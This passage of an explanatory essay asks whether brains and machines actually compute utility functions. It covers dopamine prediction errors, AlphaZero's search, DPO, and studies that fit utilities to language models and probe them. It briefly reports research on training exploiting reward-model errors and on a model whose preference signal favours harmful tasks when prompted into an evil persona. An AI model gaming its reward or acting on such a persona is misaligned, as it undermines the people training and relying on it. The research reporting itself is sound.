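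Bartra and colleagues conclude that these two regions form a valuation system whose signal applies across different kinds of goods. This is better evidence for a common scale than the juice experiments provide, but a sphere with a radius of 10 millimetres holds many millions of neurons, and separate groups within it could respond to money and to juice. Studies in which people trade one good for another give more direct evidence. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes one in which activity in part of one of these regions tracked the rate at which participants exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces.

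Another weakness is that the studies measured value in many different ways. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, therefore pooled 24 studies, with 731 participants in total, that all used the same kind of auction. In this auction, a participant bids for an item such as a snack, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant buys the snack at that price. The bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best to bid exactly what the snack is worth to her. The ventral striatum again responded more to goods with higher bids.

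No imaging study can show that the process that chooses uses the signal, because imaging doesn't alter anything.

### The case against a common scale

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) deny that the brain normally chooses by computing values. By value they mean a number that an option has on its own, on a single scale for every kind of good. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they have to. But someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to, because they can pick the orange if they are thirsty or the car if they need to travel.

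One objection is that most experiments use only a few options. Suppose neurons respond arbitrarily to the identity of three juices. A neuron's responses to the three could fall in six orders, one of which matches the animal's order of preference. About a sixth of the neurons would then appear to track value by chance, and another sixth would appear to track it in reverse. Researchers do find both kinds of neurons, along with a majority that have no relation to value.

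Hayden and Niv propose a test that an identity code should fail. If neurons represent value on an additive scale, then two symbols that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as a different symbol that promises 0.2 ml. The animal must never have seen the pair before, or it could have learned the pair as a new item. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had done this. A 2019 study from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory comes closest, though it did not run this test. It offered monkeys bundles of two juices and found orbitofrontal signals that matched the animals' indifference between bundles, which is difficult to explain by identity alone.

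They also describe a "neuroeconomic relativity problem". To tell neurons that represent value from neurons that represent preference, we would need a case where value and preference differ. But we can measure value only through preference, so we could never recognise such a case. This is a serious problem for someone who thinks that utilities are psychologically real, but not for behaviourists about utility, who do not expect to find a utility function in a neuron.

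Their alternative is that the brain learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. They give the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens whatever works better than expected may end up always taking the third action, with the four actions at strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as it can, but if we read its strengths as values, we would conclude that the fourth action is as bad as the first.

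An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in 2015 supports this. People learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. Suppose, for illustration, that the worse winning option gains £1 a quarter of the time and the better losing option loses £1 a quarter of the time, so they are worth 25p and −25p on average. When participants later chose between options like these, they tended to take the one that loses money, because they had learned to pick it over the worse option in its own pair. But a brain that stored each option's value relative to its usual alternative would make the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against the brain storing absolute values than against it storing values at all.

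### Comparison without values

*Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) sorts theories of choice by how much they rely on comparison. In value-first theories, such as expected utility theory, the brain gives each option a number that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and chooses the option with the highest number. In other theories, the brain still assigns numbers, but they depend on the alternatives, as when a salary feels smaller because a colleague earns more. In comparison-only theories, the brain compares options without giving any of them a number, as a balance scale tips towards the heavier object without measuring the weight of either.

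An experiment on gambling challenges value-first theories. People were asked to pick from a list the amount that a 50% chance of £200 was worth to them. When the list was £40, £50, £60 and £70, the most popular answer was £60. When it was £90, £100, £110 and £120, the most popular answer was £100. No single value explains both answers, because someone who valued the gamble at £60 should have picked £90 from the second list, and someone who valued it at £100 should have picked £70 from the first. In another experiment, people offered more money to avoid an electric shock if it was more painful than the other shocks they had recently received.

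*Decision by sampling* (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006) explains such effects with a theory that contains no scale of value. A person judges an amount by drawing other amounts from memory and the present situation, and counting how many of them it exceeds. Suppose the amounts that come to mind are £2, £5, £8, £10, £15, £20, £40, £60, £150 and £900. Then £3 exceeds one of the ten and £30 exceeds six, so an extra £27 gains five places. £100 exceeds eight and £500 exceeds nine, so an extra £400 gains only one. The person behaves as if each additional pound were worth less than the last. Economists usually explain this by the shape of a utility function, but in this theory it happens because people come across small sums more often than large ones.

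To choose between options, the person makes many such comparisons, counts how many each option has won, and takes the first option whose count reaches a threshold. An earlier section described how to recover a utility function from enough comparisons, but that procedure assumes the answers don't depend on which questions we ask. The answers about the gamble do depend on the questions, so the procedure would give different values with different lists.

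Vlaev and colleagues find similar effects in the brain. Dopamine neurons in monkeys fired over the same range whether the volumes of juice on offer were small or large. However, *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences stayed the same when the range of values changed, even though orbitofrontal cells adapted to the new range. Some later stage must correct for the adaptation, so the evidence from dopamine neurons isn't conclusive. Vlaev and colleagues also cite a review that found absolute and relative signals in different circuits, which would explain why people sometimes judge in absolute terms and sometimes in relative terms.

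If the comparison-only theories are right, people choose without obtaining the values of a utility function, so the argument from use fails for people. But drawing samples, comparing them and counting wins are simple computations, so these theories give no reason to think the brain does anything uncomputable.

### Prediction errors

In the 1990s, Schultz and his colleagues recorded from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. An unexpected drop of juice made them fire in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped. This is how an error in predicting reward should behave, and the theory of reinforcement learning has a formula for it:

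δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the animal was in, s′ is the situation that follows, and r is the reward it receives on the way. V is the animal's current estimate of the total reward still to come from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The animal raises V(s) if δ is positive, which means things have gone better than it estimated, and lowers V(s) if δ is negative.

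Suppose the juice gives a reward of 1, nothing follows it, and the animal corrects its estimate by half of each error.

| Trial | V(light) before the juice | δ at the juice | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

After many trials V(light) is close to 1, so the juice causes almost no error. If the juice doesn't come, the error δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The light comes when the animal expects no juice, so with γ = 0.9 it causes an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.

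The animal never computes the utility of a world in this process. Some other mechanism supplies r, and V is an estimate the animal builds from the rewards it has received in past situations. In the actor-critic model, which many researchers have linked to the brain, the critic learns V, and the actor uses the errors to adjust how readily the animal takes each action. Hayden and Niv point out that neither component holds a value for each action. But they concede that r has to combine different kinds of reward into one quantity, so their view still needs something like a common scale for rewards, even if the animal doesn't rate its options on that scale.

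The quantity V estimates is also a computable function of the rewards. When γ is below 1 and rewards have an upper limit, rewards in the far future hardly count, as with the good days in the first section. A learner of this kind can't want a button pushed on some day without caring which day. If a push gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, a push 50 days away is worth less than 0.01.

Setting γ to 1 would remove the preference for an early push, but the learner could then put off pushing forever without correcting its estimate of V. Suppose that every day without a push looks the same to it, and that it estimates V at 1 because it expects to push eventually. Each day it waits, δ is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the estimate stays at 1. With γ = 0.9, discounting would make the error on the first day 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and further errors would bring the estimate below 0.01 within about 100 days.

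### Innate rewards and learned values

The formula doesn't specify where r comes from. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an answer that divides the brain into two systems. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which the genome largely specifies, produce rewards in response to things like sweetness, pain, warmth and some social signals. The cortex, the striatum and several other regions start with almost no knowledge. They learn a model of the world and learn to estimate how good each thought is from the rewards that follow it.

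The innate circuits reward thoughts whose content they can't represent. A woman may be pleased to have paid off her mortgage, though no circuit in her brainstem contains the concept of a mortgage. Her cortex has learned that debt goes with worry and freedom from debt with relief, and this learned estimate makes the thought of the last payment attractive. She can therefore want things far more abstract than anything her innate circuits detect.

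On this account, two things in the brain resemble a utility function. The innate reward mechanism is fixed and fairly simple, but it scores what is happening to the body, not whole worlds. The learned estimates cover anything she can think about, but they keep changing, and they score thoughts, which are finite models inside her head. Functions on such models are trivially computable. Byrnes offers this as a hypothesis about how the whole brain is organised. The experiments on juice don't test it, but it fits the finding that value signals depend on learning and on the animal's current needs.

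The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2024 that the brain treats reward as evidence about a person's values, much as it treats light on the retina as evidence about objects. In their view, people don't fully know their own values, which are distinct from both their rewards and their learned estimates.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she values making pottery. If she values it, she has an 80% chance of enjoying an evening pottery class, and if she doesn't, she has a 30% chance. She takes the class and enjoys it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she values pottery is now 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 73%. If she then finds out that someone had put a drug in her tea that makes any activity enjoyable, her enjoyment is not evidence about whether she values pottery, and she should go back to 50%. A learner that only follows the formula for δ would raise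 its estimate in both cases.

This explains why people who know that a drug would give them enormous pleasure often don't conclude that the drug is what they have wanted all along. But if rewards are evidence about values, it isn't obvious what the values are. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a character in a novel. Readers can learn more about Harry Potter and be wrong about him, although no such person exists. Similarly, the brain can have a model in which "my values" cause its rewards, and can improve that model, without containing a separate object that the model describes. If so, neuroscientists could find every reward signal and every estimate of value in the brain without finding the values themselves.

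### What the module would have to do for the button

Suppose a person wants the button pushed on some day and doesn't care which. If the orbitofrontal cortex works as Padoa-Schioppa thinks, then when she gets a chance to push the button, cells there will represent how good that offer is compared with a cup of coffee. The offer is an event, like the general's plans, and the cells can represent its value without information about what happens on every later day. If Hayden and Niv are right, she may have only a learned tendency to push such buttons, leaving nothing for a module to evaluate.

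On Byrnes's account, a person can wish that someone will push the button one day because she finds that thought attractive. Her brain computes the attraction from the thought and doesn't have to check whether anyone ever pushes the button. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, that attraction would be evidence about her values, which could include an uncomputable utility function such as the procrastination utility. Her neurons would then have to compute only a current best guess about her values, which they could revise throughout her life.

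## How machines implement what they optimise

For many machines, we can look up what the machine evaluates, when it does so and which part does the evaluating, because engineers designed these things, whereas neuroscientists have to infer from recordings whether a brain computes values. These facts are harder to find for a large neural network that has learned its behaviour from examples, because nobody wrote down how it chooses.

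### A handwritten evaluator with a planner

In the design closest to Demski's black-box picture, a planner searches through options and a separate evaluator scores them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a classic example, the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish. Its evaluator scored a position as a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king.

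The planner scored moves as if each player would pick their own best move. Suppose White can play A or B, and higher scores are better for White. After A, Black can reach positions that score 1 or 0.5. After B, Black can reach positions that score 3 or −1. Black will take the lower score in both cases, so A is worth 0.5, B is worth −1, and White should play A. If the program examines A first and then finds the reply to B that scores −1, it can drop B without examining any other replies. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta search.

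Stockfish's evaluator was reliable only for quiet positions, so the program played out any pending captures before it scored a position. When six or fewer pieces were left, or sometimes seven, it could look up the best move in a table computed by working backwards from positions where the game was over.

Alpha-beta search needs only the order of the scores, so it can also run on comparisons between positions. Silver and colleagues mention an earlier program, DeepChess, whose neural network took two positions and judged which was better. It learned from the games of human experts and played at the level of a strong grandmaster. DeepChess is therefore a working example of the design in which an agent compares options without scoring each one.

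### AlphaZero's tree search

Silver and colleagues built AlphaZero, which replaced the handwritten evaluator with a neural network. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move, which serves as a first guess about which moves are worth examining. It also outputs a value v, which estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss, through 0 for a draw, to 1 for a win.

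To choose a move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations by running many short simulations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation of this kind into four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The network estimates the value of the new position.
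4. **Backup.** The program uses this value to update the average value of every move on the path that led there.

In the selection step, the program has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves it has hardly tried. It picks the move a with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that took move a, and P(a) is the network's first guess. N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken a from this position, N is the number for all moves together, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the rule in this form. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations:

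| Move | Average value | First guess | Simulations | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation tries move B because the program has already tried A many times. If B does badly, its average falls and the search returns to A. In a match, once the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

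In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues think that averaging the evaluations of positions may have helped AlphaZero, because errors in an average tend to cancel out. Stockfish's alpha-beta search instead passes the evaluator's largest errors up to the top of the tree, much as a search for the highest score favours overrated options.

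### Where AlphaZero's values come from

AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself. At the end of each game, the rules determined the result z, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² of its prediction v for positions from the game. Suppose similar positions led to 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average result, (60 − 10)/100 = 0.5. Training also moved the network's first guesses about moves towards the proportions in which the search had tried them, so later searches started from better guesses.

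The rules therefore give exact scores only to finished games, including those finished in simulation. All other values are estimates learned from earlier results. This fits Demski's reply that learned estimates need feedback from something that computes U. The feedback is sparse because each game provides only one result, compared with a new set of move proportions for every turn. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, this can slow the learning of values.

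Some chess games could last a very long time. Silver and colleagues stopped any game that exceeded a maximum number of moves and counted it as a draw, so AlphaZero learned to win within that limit.

In Jeffrey-Bolker terms, v estimates the desirability of the event "the game reaches this position", and AlphaZero uses these estimates to choose its moves. The utility of a complete game matters mainly in training.

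MuZero, the program presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), relies even less on exact scores. It searches inside a learned model that predicts the reward for each imagined move and the value of the situation that follows, so every score in its search is an estimate.

### Rewards computed only in training

Language models usually generate a response without searching for the best one. Developers first train them to predict text, and then often use human judgements to make their responses more helpful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure. People choose between two responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a number so that the difference between two numbers predicts which response people will pick. This prediction uses the formula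 from the earlier discussion of unreliable comparisons.

The language model then generates new responses, and the reward model scores them. Training adjusts the language model to increase its average reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. The penalty is partly there to keep the responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate, which limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors.

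The reward model usually isn't running when the trained language model answers a user. Developers can use it to pick the best of several responses, but the language model can generate them without it. The premise that using U requires obtaining its values is therefore true of the training process, but not of the trained model.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the reward model from training as well. They start from the best policy for a given reward, where a policy π gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. If π_ref is the original policy and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it, the best policy is

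π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 2 and 0. The original model gives each a probability of 50%, and the best policy gives them 88% and 12%. The logarithms in the formula are then 0.57 and −1.43. Each is 1.43 below the true reward, so they still differ by 2, as the true rewards do.

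Working out Z(x) for a real prompt would take far too much computation, because it means adding up a term for every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when we compare the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Training can therefore adjust π directly until the differences in reward predict people's choices. It uses the logarithms but never fits a separate reward model or works out the full reward of any response.

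The method matched or outperformed the standard procedure at summarising text and answering single questions, in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

Rafailov and colleagues call a language model "secretly a reward model", but it need not contain an evaluator. For any two policies that assign some probability to every response, β times the logarithm of their ratio is a reward for which the first policy is optimal. Even a model trained to insult its users would therefore be optimal for some implicit reward. Calculating that reward also requires the original model's probabilities, which the finished system doesn't use.

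### Utilities fitted to language models

A language model might develop something like a utility module in training, even though nobody gives it one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and they varied the order of the options.

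They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the models didn't always give the same answer, the fit treats each utility as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

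Larger models had more coherent preferences. For the largest models, preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

These outcomes are events rather than worlds. Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to Jeffrey's averaging rule by comparing a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the average of its utilities for wins by particular Democrats, weighted by their chances. The two values were closer in more capable models.

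They also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the network's activity carries information about its preferences, but not that the network uses this information to choose. To test whether it does, they asked open questions, such as which museum painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

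This is relevant to whether a system without a built-in utility function can come to behave as if it had one. It is not directly relevant to whether a utility function must be computable, because a table with 500 entries can hold all the fitted utilities.

### Do the fitted utilities explain other behaviour?

A model's answers can form a coherent ranking that doesn't reflect its preferences. For example, a good model would answer consistently if we asked it which of two cities had more people, and we could use its answers to fit a "utility" to every city. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) includes factual comparisons like these alongside judgements about which joke is funnier and which person should be sacrificed. Its title states a further objection, that several hidden rankings predict the answers better than one.

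The order of the options can also affect the answers. A model that always answers "A" will look indifferent between all outcomes once we average over both orders. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, found large position effects in several, and corrected for them. They also had the models carry out their chosen tasks, so the choices had consequences. More capable models again had fewer cycles in their preferences. Some of the preferences were hard to explain by training. For example, models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. But Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Yamin and others (2026), which found only moderate coherence between what models say they prefer and what they choose.

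Utilities fitted in one setting may not apply in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models' answers to questions about their preferences with their choices in strategic games. The models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's in their answers, but gave less weight to the partner's payoff and to effects on the environment in the games.

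Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and incident reports, and to translate texts. The prompt said that if the model's entry won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model ranked high in one version and low in the other. Other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

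| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks highly, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since an appeal to make an effort improved their work. Promises of harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models did react to some promised outcomes. A function can therefore predict nearly all of a model's choices between outcomes and yet have no visible effect on how well the model works towards them. One could object that a model has little reason to believe in the sponsor, or that developers had trained the models to resist harmful requests in particular. But the experiment undermines the inference that a model with a coherent ranking of outcomes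 has a goal that guides everything it does.

### A signal that controls choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to an evaluator found inside a language model. They had two models repeatedly choose between two tasks to complete, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from each model's activity. On tasks left out of its training, the probe's predictions for Gemma-3-27B had a correlation of 0.87 with the fitted utilities.

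The weights of such a probe define a direction in the network's activity, which Gilg and colleagues call a preference vector. They added this vector to Gemma's activity at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the change. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference vector affected Gemma's choices much more than electric currents affected monkeys' choices between juices.

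The vector also responded to changes in the model's preferences. When Gemma acted as a helpful assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below similar harmless ones. When Gemma was prompted to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points above the harmless ones. For comparison, Gilg and colleagues used a probe on a network that only encodes the content of a text. That probe still scored the harmful tasks lower, so the wording of the conversation alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal.

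The signal does well by the earlier criteria for a utility module. It puts many kinds of tasks on one scale, and altering it changes choices in the predicted direction. But the probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, so the signal may represent something broader than how strongly the model prefers an outcome. Nobody has shown that it is separate from the model's probability estimates. The vector is also a direction in activity that the network uses for many other purposes, not a distinct part of the network, and its scores depend on the character the model is playing.

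Zhou and Ackerman's result is compatible with this one, because a model could use an evaluative signal to choose between two tasks without using it to decide how carefully to write an essay.

### Planning inside a network

Some networks learn to plan without a separate planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The designers gave the network no explicit model for predicting the effects of its moves.

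The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the board, the direction (if any) from which the player would next enter that square and the direction (if any) in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately, as we would expect if the network had used the time to improve its plan.

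To test whether these plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a long route and a short one, which the player normally took. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last of the network's three layers made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns. In levels where the choice was between two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

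This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. It consists of examples where the network seems to plan a direct route, then replace it with a longer one because the direct route is blocked. A process that extends routes until they connect a box to a target could do the same without scoring any of them. The interventions changed which route was in the plan, not any estimate of how good a route was, so they don't reveal a separate evaluator.

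*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines a neural network with tree search, but Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe of its internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run. Changing the activity at squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network proposed.

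*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that habits the network has learned can override what it finds by looking ahead when it chooses a move.

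If a network represents several lines of play and outputs one move, something in it must favour that move over the others. This could be an internal score, a comparison or a learned habit, and we can't tell which from evidence that the network represents future moves. The table groups the machines by what researchers have identified in them.

| Evaluation | Examples | What the machine scores or compares | Which part does this |
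|---|---|---|---|
| At run time | Stockfish, AlphaZero, MuZero | Positions or predicted situations | An evaluator that the search consults |
| At run time, without a distinct part | Gemma-3-27B | Tasks on offer | A direction in the network's shared activity |
| In training only | Language models trained with a reward model | Responses | A reward model, usually absent when the system acts |
| Comparison only | DeepChess | Pairs of positions | A network that the search consults |
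| Comparison only, in training | Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of responses | People, whose choices adjust the policy directly |
| None identified | The Sokoban network, Leela's move-proposing network | Unknown, though both represent future moves | Unknown |
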